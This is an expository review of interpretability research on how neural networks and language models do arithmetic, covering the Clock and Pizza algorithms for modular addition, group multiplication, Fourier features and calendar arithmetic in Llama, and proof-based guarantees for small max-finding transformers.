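The measures can help explain a jump that has already happened but cannot predict one, because a researcher has to know which frequencies the finished network uses before calculating either measure. Nanda and colleagues acknowledge that they could not tell in advance when the jump would come, and that both measures apply only to small networks on this one task.

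### The Clock and the Pizza

In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) asked whether networks always learn this algorithm, which they named the Clock. They compared two one-layer transformers with p = 59. One had ordinary attention. The other had constant attention weights, so its attention layer could only add the two embeddings. Both transformers reached perfect accuracy and arranged the numbers in circles.

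The network with constant attention had no obvious way to multiply cos(wa) by cos(wb). Zhong and colleagues found that it used a different algorithm, the Pizza, which starts by adding the two points:

cos(wa) + cos(wb) = 2 cos(w(a − b)/2) cos(w(a + b)/2)

sin(wa) + sin(wb) = 2 cos(w(a − b)/2) sin(w(a + b)/2)

The resulting point lies inside the circle, on a line through the centre at the angle w(a + b)/2. That is half the angle the network needs. To double it, the network can use absolute values, since |cos t| − |sin t| is close to cos 2t. ReLU neurons compute absolute values easily, because |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). The final scores at one frequency are:

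Clock: cos(w(a + b − c))

Pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| cos(w(a + b − c))

The extra factor in the Pizza depends on how far apart the two inputs are. With p = 7 and k = 1, the sums 4 + 4, 3 + 5 and 2 + 6 all equal 1 mod 7. The Clock gives the correct answer a score of 1 in each case, while the Pizza gives it 1.00, 0.62 and 0.22. The average of two numbers on nearly opposite sides of the circle is near the centre, where the network can barely distinguish which line the point is on. It needs circles with other frequencies to cover these cases.

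Zhong and colleagues used this difference to tell the algorithms apart. Their measure, distance irrelevance, is the variation in the correct answer's logit among pairs with the same a − b, divided by the variation among all pairs. A low value means the logit depends mostly on a − b, as in the Pizza algorithm. The network with constant attention scored 0.17, and the one with ordinary attention scored 0.85.

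*The Clock and the Pizza* also measures how the logits respond to small changes in each input's embedding. The Pizza algorithm adds the embeddings first, so changing either one has the same effect, whereas in the Clock algorithm the effects generally differ. On a scale where 100 percent means identical effects, the Pizza network scored 99 percent and the Clock network scored 33 percent.

Removing all but the three main circles from each network's embedding left accuracy at 100 percent with ordinary attention but lowered it to 91 percent with constant attention. With one circle left, the constant-attention network got only 33 percent of pairs right, and its accuracy fell to zero at particular values of a − b, as the Pizza formula predicts.

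Small changes to the set-up could switch a network from one algorithm to the other, even with the same training data. Zhong and colleagues varied the strength of attention continuously from constant to ordinary attention and found a fairly sharp boundary between the two algorithms, with the Pizza on the weak-attention side. Wider networks needed stronger attention before they switched to the Clock, and some networks seemed to mix the two.

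### Are they really different algorithms?

Two papers from 2025 with overlapping authorship argue that the distinction is mostly superficial. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm* compares both algorithms to the Chinese Remainder Theorem. The theorem implies, for example, that a number's remainders after division by 7 and by 13 determine its remainder after division by 91. Each of the two remainders narrows the 91 possibilities, and only one possibility fits both. A neuron with a single frequency narrows the possible answers more roughly, by responding to a group of answers that lie close together on its circle. Neurons with other frequencies respond to other groups, and the right answer is the one that the groups share.

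This account covers the Clock, the Pizza and ordinary MLPs because it leaves out how each network computes its waves. The paper describes it as a template that different circuits can implement differently. To predict the effect of an ablation, one would still need to know which circuit the network has.

Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, go further and argue that the Clock does not occur in practice. They found that in two networks published by Zhong and colleagues, one for each algorithm, the neurons at a given frequency received almost exactly the sum of the two points, which is the first step of the Pizza. They then trained 703 networks of each type and recorded which input pairs activated each neuron most. Networks with ordinary and constant attention gave very similar results, while networks that received the two embeddings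 side by side, instead of added together, gave quite different ones.

Their evidence that ordinary attention also relies heavily on addition is good, but "the same algorithm" is too strong. Their tests found small but statistically significant differences between the two kinds of attention, and they rate the difference on the symmetry measure from Zhong and colleagues as very strong. They also report that with ordinary attention, a few neurons receive an additional term in which the two inputs are already multiplied. Most plausibly, these networks do some of the multiplication in the attention layer and leave most of it to the neurons.

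Not every network behaves like a Pizza. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) reports distance irrelevance between 0.976 and 0.990 in networks trained with several different learning rules at p = 31, which is more Clock-like than the original Clock. These networks have separate weights for the two inputs. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues also found high values in networks that keep the inputs separate, and suspect that the measure mainly detects whether neurons treat a and b differently. If so, a high value is good evidence against the Pizza but does not prove that the network uses the Clock.

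### Group multiplication

The dispute over group multiplication followed a similar course. Chughtai and colleagues generalised the Fourier algorithm using representation theory, which assigns a matrix to each member of a group so that multiplying the matrices corresponds to combining the members. An irreducible representation is one that cannot be split into smaller ones. For clock arithmetic, these are essentially rotations, one for each frequency.

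Their proposed algorithm looks up the matrices for a and b, multiplies them, and multiplies the result by the inverse of the matrix for each possible answer c. The score for c is the trace of the final product, the sum of its diagonal entries, which is largest when the product is the identity matrix, as it is when c is correct. In clock arithmetic, the trace is 2cos(w(a + b − c)), which is the score from Nanda and colleagues. In a network trained on S5, two representations explained 85 percent of the variation in the logits.

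Stander and colleagues found no evidence that such networks multiply matrices, except in a trivial case where each matrix is just 1 or −1. They found neurons whose inputs were nearly constant on cosets. For example, one neuron stays at zero when the combined reordering puts a certain object in a certain place, and tends to activate otherwise. With enough such neurons, the network can find the answer by elimination. A function that is constant on cosets also has a sparse Fourier transform, so much of the evidence for matrix multiplication also fitted the coset account. Replacing ReLU with the absolute value lowered the loss, which the coset account predicts and the matrix account does not.

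Wu and colleagues concluded that both teams had described single neurons correctly but not how the neurons work together. In their account, each neuron's weights come from a representation that rearranges a small set of vectors. This produces both the sparse Fourier transform and the cosets. It also explains why networks in the earlier data learned one four-dimensional representation of S5 much more often than another of the same size. The more common one needs 5 vectors, and so 5² = 25 neurons, while the other needs 10 vectors and 100 neurons.

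With this explanation, Wu and colleagues could guarantee at least 95 percent accuracy for 45 of their 100 networks, in about a third of the time an exhaustive check takes. For roughly half of the networks they could guarantee nothing, and many of these departed from the explanation in identifiable ways. They also repeated the causal experiments of Stander and colleagues on a network that could not have been using cosets, and the results were in the same direction as before. Although those experiments could have counted against the coset account, their results give it little support.

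*Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proves part of the unified account. It shows that for any finite group, training drives each neuron to a single irreducible representation (together with its mirror image, where that is different), and that the surviving weights have the simple form that Wu and colleagues had read from trained networks. The proof covers a simplified setting in which the neurons square their inputs, the network trains on the complete table, and its outputs start out small. It does not establish the part of the account that involves cosets.

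He et al. also predict a flaw in how the network does modular addition. Squaring cos(wa) + cos(wb) gives the product the network needs, but also the square of each term, which produces smaller peaks at 2a and 2b (mod p) in the final scores. For 3 + 5 with p = 7, the wrong answers 6 and 3 should therefore also get raised scores.

Other theoretical work explains which frequencies a network learns. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) traces each neuron's frequency to its random starting weights. Within each neuron, one frequency gains an early lead and crowds out the others. In *Sequential Group Composition*, Marchetti, Kunin and colleagues (2026) prove that two-layer networks starting from very small weights learn one irreducible representation at a time, in an order that depends on the input encoding.

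### What made Fourier analysis work

The most important advantage was the clock's symmetry, which mathematicians already understood. Sines and cosines are the natural functions for describing shifts around a circle. The same waves can appear in very different networks. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) reports the products of sines and cosines from step 2 in an image generator that takes pictures of a and b and produces a picture of the answer.

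Fourier analysis depends on choosing the right waves for the task. In modular multiplication, the answer is the remainder when a × b is divided by p, and earlier researchers reported that networks used all frequencies with no clear pattern. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (Nguyen, 2026) argues that they had used the wrong Fourier transform. With p = 7, for example, the powers of 3 cycle through 1, 3, 2, 6, 4, 5. Multiplying two numbers in this list means adding their positions, counting from zero and wrapping around after position 5. For 2 × 6, positions 2 and 3 add up to position 5, which holds the right answer, 5. After relabelling the numbers by position, Nguyen found a sparse pattern like the one for addition. An analyst who did not know this piece of number theory could easily have concluded that the network had no tidy algorithm.

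Nanda and colleagues chose the Fourier basis after Tom Lieberum, one of the team, noticed that the network's activations were periodic. The pattern was so clear because they could run every pair of inputs and plot a neuron's activation for each one. They also needed this complete table of activations to take Fourier transforms over both inputs. No such table exists for a language model, although researchers have reported Fourier features there too.

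Because the network had only one task, the team could delete everything outside the five frequencies without damaging some other ability. Regularisation also helped by removing the memorised answers that would otherwise have obscured the waves. An analyst who had stopped training after 5,000 passes would have found both memorisation and the wave-based method in the same weights.

### Why the task does not settle the mechanism

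Knowing the task told researchers where to look, but not which algorithm they would find. The Clock and the Pizza both give perfect accuracy and both start by placing numbers on circles, so neither observation can distinguish them. Even a fairly close fit to the logits is weak evidence. *Grokking Can Be Steered* tested the Clock and Pizza formulas on artificial logits, and each formula explained 81 percent of the variation in logits built exactly from the other.

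To decide between two algorithms, a researcher has to think of both and then find something on which they differ, such as whether the logits depend on a − b. Zhong and colleagues had a reason to look for a second algorithm because they had removed the network's most obvious way to multiply. Without that change, the Clock might still have seemed like the only answer.

Some networks may also use algorithms that nobody has described. Zhong and colleagues limited their main comparison to networks with almost perfectly circular embeddings, which made up 34 percent of their one-layer transformers and between 6 and 12 percent of those with two to four layers. They found other networks whose numbers lay along lines or more complicated curves, and left these for future study. Their cutoff was strict, and some of the excluded networks may use ordinary waves in a less tidy form, especially since *Uncovering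 a Universal Abstract Algorithm* reports wave-like neurons in every architecture it covers. Still, the measures that separate the Clock from the Pizza were developed on the networks with the cleanest circles, a minority of those trained.

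## Do language models add the way small modular-addition models do?

By 2024, researchers had found Fourier features in language models doing ordinary addition. Neel Nanda had guessed in 2022 that none of his Fourier work on modular addition would generalise to other problems. His guess was reasonable because numbers wrap around in modular addition, which lets a network use waves, but they don't wrap around in ordinary addition.

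### Waves in ordinary addition

In *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*, Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned GPT-2-XL, a language model with 48 layers and about 1.5 billion parameters, to add two numbers no larger than 260. The questions were short sentences such as "Put together 15 and 93". The fine-tuned model answered 99.7 percent of new questions correctly.

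To see how the answer developed, they multiplied the residual stream at each layer by the model's final output matrix, which gives a provisional prediction for that layer. Between layers 20 and 30 this prediction was usually wrong, but often within 10 of the right answer. They then did the same with the output of each attention layer and MLP. Some of these raised the logits of all numbers near the answer. Others raised the logits of every number with the right remainder. For 15 + 93, for example, the MLP in layer 33 favoured all even numbers. When Zhou and colleagues applied a Fourier transform to these logits, the strongest fast waves had periods of about 2, 2.5, 5 and 10. (The period is the distance between peaks, so a wave with period 10 can peak at 8, 18, 28 and so on.)

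Waves are useful here because we write numbers in base 10. The last digit of a sum depends only on the last digits of the inputs, so finding it is addition mod 10. In the example, 15 + 93 is even and leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 5, so it ends in 8. If the model also has a rough estimate that the sum is between 100 and 115, the answer must be 108.

Zhou and colleagues tested this by removing either the slow waves (periods above about 10) or the fast ones from the outputs of different components. The table gives the accuracy after each removal.

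| Waves removed | From attention | From MLPs | From both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 99.1% | 35.9% | 5.9% |
| Fast | 78.4% | 98.1% | 27.1% |

The model's mistakes also fit the explanation. Removing slow waves from the MLPs made its answers off by 10, 50 or 100, but the last digit was still right. Removing fast waves from attention made them off by less than 6. The MLPs therefore do most of the estimating, and attention contributes more to finding remainders. The MLPs must help with remainders too, since removing fast waves from both did far more damage than removing them from attention alone.

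The waves came from pretraining on ordinary text. When Zhou and colleagues trained the same architecture on addition alone, starting from random weights, it reached 94.4 percent accuracy and showed no fast waves, and its wrong answers were often off by one. A smaller GPT-2 trained this way reached 54 percent, but with number embeddings copied from the pretrained model and frozen, it reached 100 percent on all five random seeds. In toy models, by contrast, training on the arithmetic itself produces the waves.

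Zhou and colleagues found similar waves in two models they had not fine-tuned, GPT-J and Phi-2. For closed models such as GPT-4, they could only look at wrong answers, which were nearly always off by a multiple of 10. This is weak evidence for Fourier features, because a model that did column addition and sometimes failed to carry would make the same mistakes.

### Numbers on a helix

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied three language models without fine-tuning them: GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama-3.1-8B. On sums of two numbers from 0 to 99, the models got 80.5, 77.2 and 98.0 percent right. Kantamneni and Tegmark proposed that the models represent a number a by combining a straight line with four circles:

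a, and cos(2πa/T) and sin(2πa/T) for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100

A point that moves along a line while it goes around a circle traces a helix, so "Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition" calls the whole shape a generalised helix. The paper uses linear regression to find the directions in the residual stream that best match the helix's nine coordinates.

A good fit doesn't show that a model uses the helix, so Kantamneni and Tegmark tested this by patching. They ran GPT-J on a problem with the wrong first number, replaced the activation at that number with the helix's approximation of the activation for the right one, and measured how far the logit of the right answer rose. At the best layer, it rose by 7.21, compared with 8.34 when they patched in the model's real activation. Nine directions chosen only to capture as much variation as possible raised it by 6.13, and a ninth-degree polynomial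 raised it by 3.09. A helix fitted to the numbers in shuffled order had no such effect, so the formula isn't flexible enough to fit anything. When they deleted the helix directions, the model did about as badly as when they deleted the whole activation.

For integer division by 5, multiplication by 1.5 and solving x − a = 0, the helix restored less of the answer than the nine general-purpose directions did. Language models evidently store information about numbers that the helix leaves out.

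Kantamneni and Tegmark describe addition in GPT-J as four steps:

1. The model represents a and b as helices at their own positions.
2. A few attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy both helices to the last position.
3. The MLPs in layers 14 to 18 turn them into a helix for a + b.
4. Later MLPs, with help from a few heads, convert that helix into logits.

They also suggest why the models don't simply add along the line. A line fits GPT-J's representations of the numbers almost perfectly (R² = 0.997), but adding along it gave the right answer less than 20 percent of the time for sums up to 100, while GPT-J itself was right more than 80 percent of the time. Neighbouring numbers are so close together on a line that a small error turns 57 into 58, whereas on a circle with period 2 they are on opposite sides.

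Kantamneni and Tegmark conclude that all three models use the Clock, the algorithm that adds two angles by multiplying their sines and cosines. The evidence doesn't quite support this because, as they acknowledge, they could not isolate the trigonometric step, in which the model would combine the helices for a and b into one for a + b. The Pizza algorithm also starts with numbers on circles and ends with the angle for their sum, but differs from the Clock in this step. Their results show that GPT-J builds a circular representation of the sum. In Llama-3.1-8B, the helix for a + b explained less of the model's behaviour, and they think Llama probably uses a modified algorithm.

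### A bag of heuristics

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2025), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, studied some of the same models and concluded that they don't use an algorithm. In their account, a language model does arithmetic with a bag of heuristics, many narrow rules that together produce the right answer.

They studied addition, subtraction, multiplication and division in GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and two Llama 3 models. Using patching, they found a circuit that accounted for 96 percent of Llama3-8B's performance on prompts it answered correctly. Within this circuit, the model needed only about 200 neurons (1.5 percent) in each of the 16 middle and late layers.

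They then plotted each of these neurons' activations for every pair of inputs, much as Nanda and colleagues had done for modular addition. Many of the plots showed simple patterns. For 226 − 68, one neuron activates because the result is between 150 and 180, and another because the result ends in 8. A third depends only on the second number and activates because its remainder when divided by 50 is between 5 and 25. The first two directly raise the logits of matching answers, including 158, and the third passes information to later layers. None of these neurons determines the answer alone, and the model reaches 158 by combining small contributions from many of them.

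Nikankin and colleagues wrote a program that assigns a neuron to a heuristic if the prompts that activate it most overlap enough with the prompts the heuristic should cover. It classified 91 percent of the important neurons. Two experiments then tested whether the classification predicts what the neurons do:

- They removed all the neurons for one heuristic. Accuracy on prompts covered by the heuristic fell by 29 percent on average, from a starting point of 95 percent, and fell less on other prompts.
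- They chose a prompt, worked out from its numbers which heuristics should apply, and removed those neurons. This did much more damage than removing equally many neurons from heuristics that didn't apply.

The prompts the model got wrong had more matching heuristic neurons on average than the prompts it got right, but together these neurons boosted the right answer slightly less. In Pythia, unlike in grokking, the heuristics developed gradually over training, with no sign that they replaced an earlier mechanism.

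The paper acknowledges that the set of heuristics depends on the people who defined it. They looked at the plots, named the patterns they recognised, and had the program search for those. Someone with a different list might have described the same neurons differently.

### Do the two accounts conflict?

Much of the disagreement is about what to call the same neurons. For example, "the result ends in 8" is a rule about a + b that repeats every 10 numbers, as one would expect from a neuron that reads a circle with period 10. Kantamneni and Tegmark found that the important neurons in GPT-J were periodic in a, b and a + b, with the same periods as the helix. Nikankin and colleagues accept that Fourier features exist but call them a partial view, because many heuristics rely on these features and others don't.

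The ablations also don't distinguish a bag of heuristics from a clock algorithm. Removing the neurons that favour answers ending in 8 should lower accuracy on problems with those answers whether the neurons are isolated rules or parts of a clock. The neurons of a modular-addition network also favour groups of answers, but researchers don't call them a bag of heuristics, because the groups fit together so well that the network is always right.

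The accounts still differ in substance. If a model first builds a representation of a + b and later layers use it, an analyst should be able to copy that representation from one problem into another. If each neuron independently raises the scores of certain answers, there may be no representation of the sum to copy.

Anthropic's 2025 study of Claude 3.5 Haiku supports an answer in between. The researchers trained a large dictionary of sparse features to stand in for the model's MLPs, then traced how the features influenced one another as the model completed "36 + 59 =". One path computed the approximate sum. In it, a feature for adding a number near 57 led to one for adding something near 36 to something near 60, which led to one for sums near 92. A second path computed the last digit, with features for the last digits 6 and 9 leading to one for sums ending in 5. Together the two paths gave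 95. When the researchers asked Claude how it had got the answer, it described carrying the one, the method taught in school.

This looks very much like the rough estimate and exact last digit that Zhou and colleagues found in GPT-2-XL, and Anthropic found it without looking for waves. But the step from 6 and 9 to 5 looks more like a lookup table than trigonometry. Anthropic's method may be partly responsible, since a sparse dictionary would probably describe ten digits on a circle as ten separate features.

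The feature for adding 6 and 9 was also active in text that contained no sums. In a list of academic references, it helped predict that volume 36 of the journal *Polymer* came out in 1995, because the journal's volume numbers start from a year ending in 9. When the researchers replaced it with a feature for 9 + 9, the prediction changed to 1998. Unlike many of the components in Chris Olah's early work on arithmetic, this feature was still adding in ordinary text. Claude could also use a sum as an intermediate step, as when it used the 9 from (4 + 5) × 3 to reach 27. This reuse is easier to explain if the model has general machinery for addition than if it has separate rules for each type of problem.

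### Six months after August

Months and weekdays test more directly whether the toy algorithm carries over, because they wrap around. Earlier work found that language models arrange both in circles. A model with the months on a circle could answer "What month is six months after August?" by going halfway around, as a modular-addition network would with p = 12. Models trained on modular addition repeatedly learn some version of the wave method. For example, *Assign and Add* (2026) reports that in a model trained on compositional arithmetic, the inputs to the neurons almost perfectly match a sum of two waves, one for each number.

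*Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) found that Llama-3.1-8B adds differently from small modular-addition models. To work out which month is six months after August, it treats August as 8, adds 6 to get 14, and then converts 14 to February.

The model's mistakes suggest this too. Feucht and colleagues asked the model about every month, weekday and hour of the day, with offsets of up to two full cycles.

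| Task | Accuracy, offsets up to one cycle | Accuracy, all offsets | Accuracy when the sum stays within the cycle | Accuracy when it wraps around |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Months | 82% | 65% | 100% | 55% |
| Weekdays | 92% | 71% | 95% | 65% |
| Hours | 97% | 71% | 100% | 61% |

If Llama added months on a circle, finding the month four months after November should be no harder than finding the month four months after January. But Llama did much worse when the sum passed the end of the year, and worse still when asked explicitly for a sum mod 7, 12 or 24.

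Feucht and colleagues used distributed alignment search (DAS) to find where the model combines its two inputs. If they had found the subspace for the starting month, patching it from "six months after October" into "two months after April" would make the model answer December, two months after October. They searched at the last position in the prompt for the offset and the answer in the same way. The table shows how often patching gave the predicted result around the MLP in layer 18.

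| Task | Starting point, before the MLP | Offset, before the MLP | Answer, after the MLP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Months | 93.4% | 97.5% | 85.2% |
| Weekdays | 98.7% | 98.5% | 98.3% |
| Hours | 94.0% | 95.6% | 94.3% |
| Ordinary addition | 61.7% | 63.8% | 96.6% |

Patching the starting month worked about 80 percentage points less often after this MLP, so the model seems to combine month and offset there. But Feucht and colleagues couldn't reliably find the circle of months at the last position until layers 22 to 25. The circle was present at the word "August" throughout, but the model didn't use it to add.

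### Moving sums between tasks

Feucht and colleagues then tested directly whether the model has a sum that can be moved, by patching between ordinary addition and the calendar questions. If so, patching the activation from "6 + 8 =" into a question about months should make the model answer February. This worked about as often as the model answered month questions correctly without patching, and at least 40 percent of the time in all three tasks.

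In the other direction, when activations from "six months after August" were patched into an addition problem, the model gave the sum, 14, or sometimes 114, in over 60 percent of cases, and it never named a month. The extra 100 may arise because sums of months are always small, so the model doesn't have to represent the hundreds digit. The activations also distinguished the sums 9 and 21, which a circle with twelve positions would put in the same place because both correspond to September.

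These experiments are better evidence than the DAS scores alone, because DAS may find a subspace that the model doesn't normally use. Feucht and colleagues trained the subspaces for the months task separately from those for addition, and nothing in that training required a sum from one task to work in the other.

Patching also helped explain the model's errors. Llama often got questions like "twenty months after October" wrong, but when the researchers patched from month questions it had failed, it produced the correct sum 63 percent of the time. The model had added correctly but failed to convert 30 into a month. The researchers did not work out how the model does this conversion.

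The results for weekdays were less clear. The patching results fit best when Monday was numbered 5 instead of 1, but a later experiment worked best with Saturday as 0, which would make Monday 2. Feucht and colleagues call this messy and don't claim to know how Llama numbers the days. Choosing the numbering after seeing the results also makes a good fit easier to get, so the results for months and hours are more convincing.

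### The 28 shared neurons

Feucht and colleagues searched the MLP in layer 18 for neurons that write mainly to the subspace DAS had found for the answer. They found 28 for addition, about 0.2 percent of the MLP's neurons. These 28 included all the neurons they found for months and weekdays, and all but one of those for hours. Setting the 28 to zero reduced accuracy from 95 to 24 percent on addition and from 81 to 37 percent on months (with offsets up to 12). When they instead kept the 28 and zeroed the MLP's other neurons, accuracy was still 86 percent on addition and 78 percent on months.

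The neurons fall into groups with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100, and none has a period of 7, 12 or 24. For 18 + 4, the neurons with period 5 together encode the remainder when 22 is divided by 5, which is 2, as a position on a circle. The other groups do the same for their own periods. Two neurons encode whether the sum is odd or even, and zeroing just those two shifted probability from the right answer to its neighbours.

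Many of these neurons individually look like Nikankin's heuristics, such as "the starting hour is a multiple of five". But they contribute to a sum that the model can use in several tasks, so "bag of heuristics" describes this part of Llama poorly. However, Feucht and colleagues studied only addition, and in the models Nikankin and colleagues studied, roughly 45 percent of the important neurons for each arithmetic operation were unique to that operation.

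The neurons may also help explain the step that Kantamneni and Tegmark couldn't isolate. Llama's MLPs are gated, so each neuron multiplies two projections of the residual stream. On the calendar tasks, about 17 of the 28 neurons have one projection that depends mainly on the starting point and another that depends mainly on the offset. A network with ReLU neurons has to multiply waves indirectly, but these neurons could do it in one step. Feucht and colleagues offer this only as a hypothesis, and on ordinary addition all 28 neurons mixed the two inputs in both projections.

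To test the waves, they trained linear probes on addition problems to read sines and cosines of the sum, then used the probe directions to steer the model's answers to calendar questions. Changing the waves to represent 6, for example, should make the model answer June. This worked on average, but only when they made the waves ten times as strong as normal. Steering worked for most targets on "seven months after January" but largely failed on "three months after January". The waves clearly affect the answer, but the need for such strong steering suggests that later layers use other information too.

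All of this comes from one model and a few phrasings of the question. Llama's accuracy on months fell from 81 to 19 percent when Feucht and colleagues asked in what month a pregnant woman would give birth. Zeroing the 28 neurons still lowered accuracy on the new wording, but the model already got most of these questions wrong, so there were few correct answers to explain.

### Spikes without structure

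Fourier analysis of a language model usually starts with a spectrum, a chart of how strong each wave is in the model's representations of numbers. *Convergent Evolution* (Fu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) showed that a tall spike at period 10 may be weak evidence that the model has learned something about last digits.

They found spikes at periods 2, 5 and 10 in every system they examined, including GPT-2, Llama 3, DeepSeek-V3, non-transformer language models, and word embeddings that predate transformers. The same spikes appeared when they used no model and just counted how often each number from 0 to 999 occurs in a body of text, presumably because people write round numbers more often than others.

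Fu and colleagues then tested whether a linear probe could read a number's remainder from its embedding. They trained several models of about 300 million parameters on the same 10 billion tokens of text. On a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect, probes on a transformer scored 96 for odd versus even and 85 for the last digit. Probes on an LSTM, an older type of recurrent network, scored no better than chance, even though the LSTM had a larger spike at period 10 than the transformer.

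The paper proves that a spike is necessary but not sufficient for a linear probe to read remainders. The spikes for a given period measure how far apart the average embeddings are when the numbers are grouped by remainder. Without spikes, the averages coincide and no linear probe can beat chance. But even when the averages are far apart, the groups can overlap if the embeddings within each group are spread out even more.

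A small example shows how this happens. Give each number from 0 to 9 a one-dimensional embedding:

| Embedding | Even numbers (0, 2, 4, 6, 8) | Odd numbers (1, 3, 5, 7, 9) | Difference between averages | Best a linear probe can do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 100% |
| B | 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 1 | 60% |

The two embeddings have the same spike at period 2 because the averages for odd and even numbers differ by the same amount in both. In A, any cutoff between 0 and 1 separates odd from even. In B, no cutoff gets more than six of the ten numbers right, and with a longer list the best score approaches 50 percent. The LSTM had the same problem as B, but with last digits.

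Fu and colleagues also changed the training text to find out where the readable structure comes from. All the transformers below had nearly the same spikes.

| Training text | Probe score for the last digit |
|---|---|
| Original | 85.4 |
| At most eight numbers in each sequence | 77.2 |
| Sequences cut to 64 tokens | 72.0 |
| At most one number in each sequence | 45.0 |
| Sequences cut to two tokens | 40.6 |
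| Numbers swapped with those from another text | 28.8 |
| Each number replaced by a random draw with the same overall frequencies | Chance |

The distribution of how often each number appears is enough to produce the spikes. To make last digits readable, the model also has to learn which words and other numbers each number appears with. Architecture and training method also matter. Giving the LSTM a residual stream like a transformer's fixed the problem, and training the transformer with a different optimiser lowered its score from 85 to 72.

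Fu and colleagues criticise earlier work, including the studies by Nanda and Zhou, for inferring modular structure from spectra. The criticism is a little unfair, because both studies also removed waves and measured how much worse the models performed, which is stronger evidence than a spectrum or a probe.

Fu and colleagues' results may explain why Zhou and colleagues found no fast waves in a model trained only on addition. All the numbers in Zhou's experiment were single tokens, and adding such tokens doesn't require remainders. When Fu and colleagues trained models on three-digit addition with one token per number, the waves varied with the random seed and the optimiser, and probes for remainders stayed near chance. With numbers of up to nine digits, the model has to write the answer in blocks of three digits, and each block is a sum mod 1000 (plus any carry). These models developed clear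 waves and nearly perfect probe scores for remainders after division by 2, 5 and 10. In base 15, the readable remainders were those after division by 3, 5 and 15.

### Which parts carried over

Nanda's guess about whether the mechanism would transfer was too pessimistic. Language models do represent numbers with sines and cosines, and removing these waves ruins their addition. But the waves' periods come from base 10 and from the way people use numbers in text, rather than from the modulus as in a modular-addition network. This is why Llama's neurons have periods of 2, 5 and 10 even when the question is about months.

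Llama is the one language model that researchers have tested for the toy models' modular-addition algorithm on tasks that wrap around, and it doesn't use that algorithm. It represents the months in a circle but doesn't use the circle to add. It may still share a smaller part of the toy mechanism, since it computes the sum's remainder for several periods and combines these remainders. Researchers don't know whether it does this by anything like the Clock or the Pizza.

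Fourier analysis worked on language models because the researchers found a part of language that resembles a toy task. Each number from 0 to 999 is a single token in Llama's vocabulary, so researchers can list them all, and the numbers have a natural order in which periodic patterns can appear. Even then, the results depended on the exact range of numbers. Kantamneni and Tegmark found a spike at period 2 in GPT-J when they analysed the numbers from 0 to 359, but not when they added 360. Longer numbers are harder to analyse because they span several tokens. *Close enough?* (2026) reviews work on ten-digit addition in which answers tend to be off by one because of noise in the carry, which would not be obvious from a spectrum of single tokens.

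A Fourier spectrum also couldn't have shown that Llama adds months in base 10. Patching could, because a sum taken from a month question should come out as 14 if the model adds in base 10 and as 2 if it adds on a circle of twelve. Without that test, an analyst who found the circle of months and knew the work on modular addition would probably have concluded that the model rotates around it. Patching and DAS therefore transferred better than Fourier analysis, but they still depended on a task simple enough for the researchers to write down both predictions in advance.

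## Can a model that finds the largest or second-largest number be fully explained?

Patching can show that a language model computes a sum, but not how much of the model's accuracy that computation explains. Researchers have tried to determine this for networks that find the largest or second-largest number in a list, because these networks are small enough for a person to read their weights directly.

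### How a small transformer finds the maximum

Gross and colleagues trained 151 small transformers to find the largest of four numbers, and the models were right on 99.92 percent of lists on average. The team worked out the mechanism in one model and then checked that the description fitted the others.

Multiplying the embeddings by the query and key matrices of the model's attention head gives an attention score for every pair of numbers. The score depends almost entirely on the number the head is attending to, and rises by about 1.24 each time that number goes up by one. Because softmax exponentiates the scores, each number gets about 3.4 times as much weight as a number one smaller. For the list 10, 40, 38, 41, the head puts about 76 percent of its weight on 41, 22 percent on 40, 2 percent on 38 and almost nothing on 10.

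A second table, computed from the value and output matrices, shows which logits rise when the head attends to a number. For all but the smallest numbers, the number's own logit rises most. The model therefore attends mainly to the largest number and copies it. The order of the list hardly matters, and deleting the position-dependent part of the attention scores did not change accuracy.

### Turning the explanation into a proof

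Running a model on every possible list takes about 140 trillion arithmetic operations. Gross and colleagues wrote 102 proof strategies, most of which use the explanation to avoid some of this work while still guaranteeing a minimum accuracy.

One strategy checks only lists with at most three different numbers. For the list 5, 20, 50, 12, it checks simpler lists that have the same maximum and the same last number, such as 5, 5, 50, 12 and 20, 20, 50, 12. The head's output is a weighted average, so if the model gets all the simpler lists right, it must also get the original right. If the model fails any of them, the proof counts the original as a mistake, even though the model may well get it right. This strategy proves that the model is at least 95.3 percent accurate, with about four million times less computation than the exhaustive check.

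To save more, a proof can't go through every combination of three numbers. It can treat all the numbers well below the maximum as one group and assume that the head copies whichever would do the most damage. But making such worst-case assumptions separately for each part of the model weakens the proof. Suppose, with invented numbers, that two parts contribute 10 and 0 to the right answer's lead over a wrong one on some lists, and 0 and 10 on others. The lead is always 10, but adding up the worst case for each part gives 0. Gross and colleagues avoided much of this loss by moving the second part's average contribution into the first part before taking worst cases.

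| Proof strategy | Arithmetic operations, roughly | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run every list | 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| Check lists with at most three different numbers | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Treat small numbers as a group | 2 million | 70.2% |
| The same, without moving averages | 2 million | 34.9% |
| Treat small numbers as a group and don't multiply out the attention matrices | 2 million | 31.6% |

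The proofs that rely on all of the explanation "attend to the largest number and copy it" guarantee only about 70 percent accuracy at best, even though the explanation sounds complete. The 95.3 percent bound uses much less of the explanation and is strong mostly because the architecture is simple. Gross and colleagues also found that a bound can help assess an explanation. Among proofs that simplify the table of attention scores to a single pattern, the guarantee tended to be higher for models whose tables were closer to that pattern.

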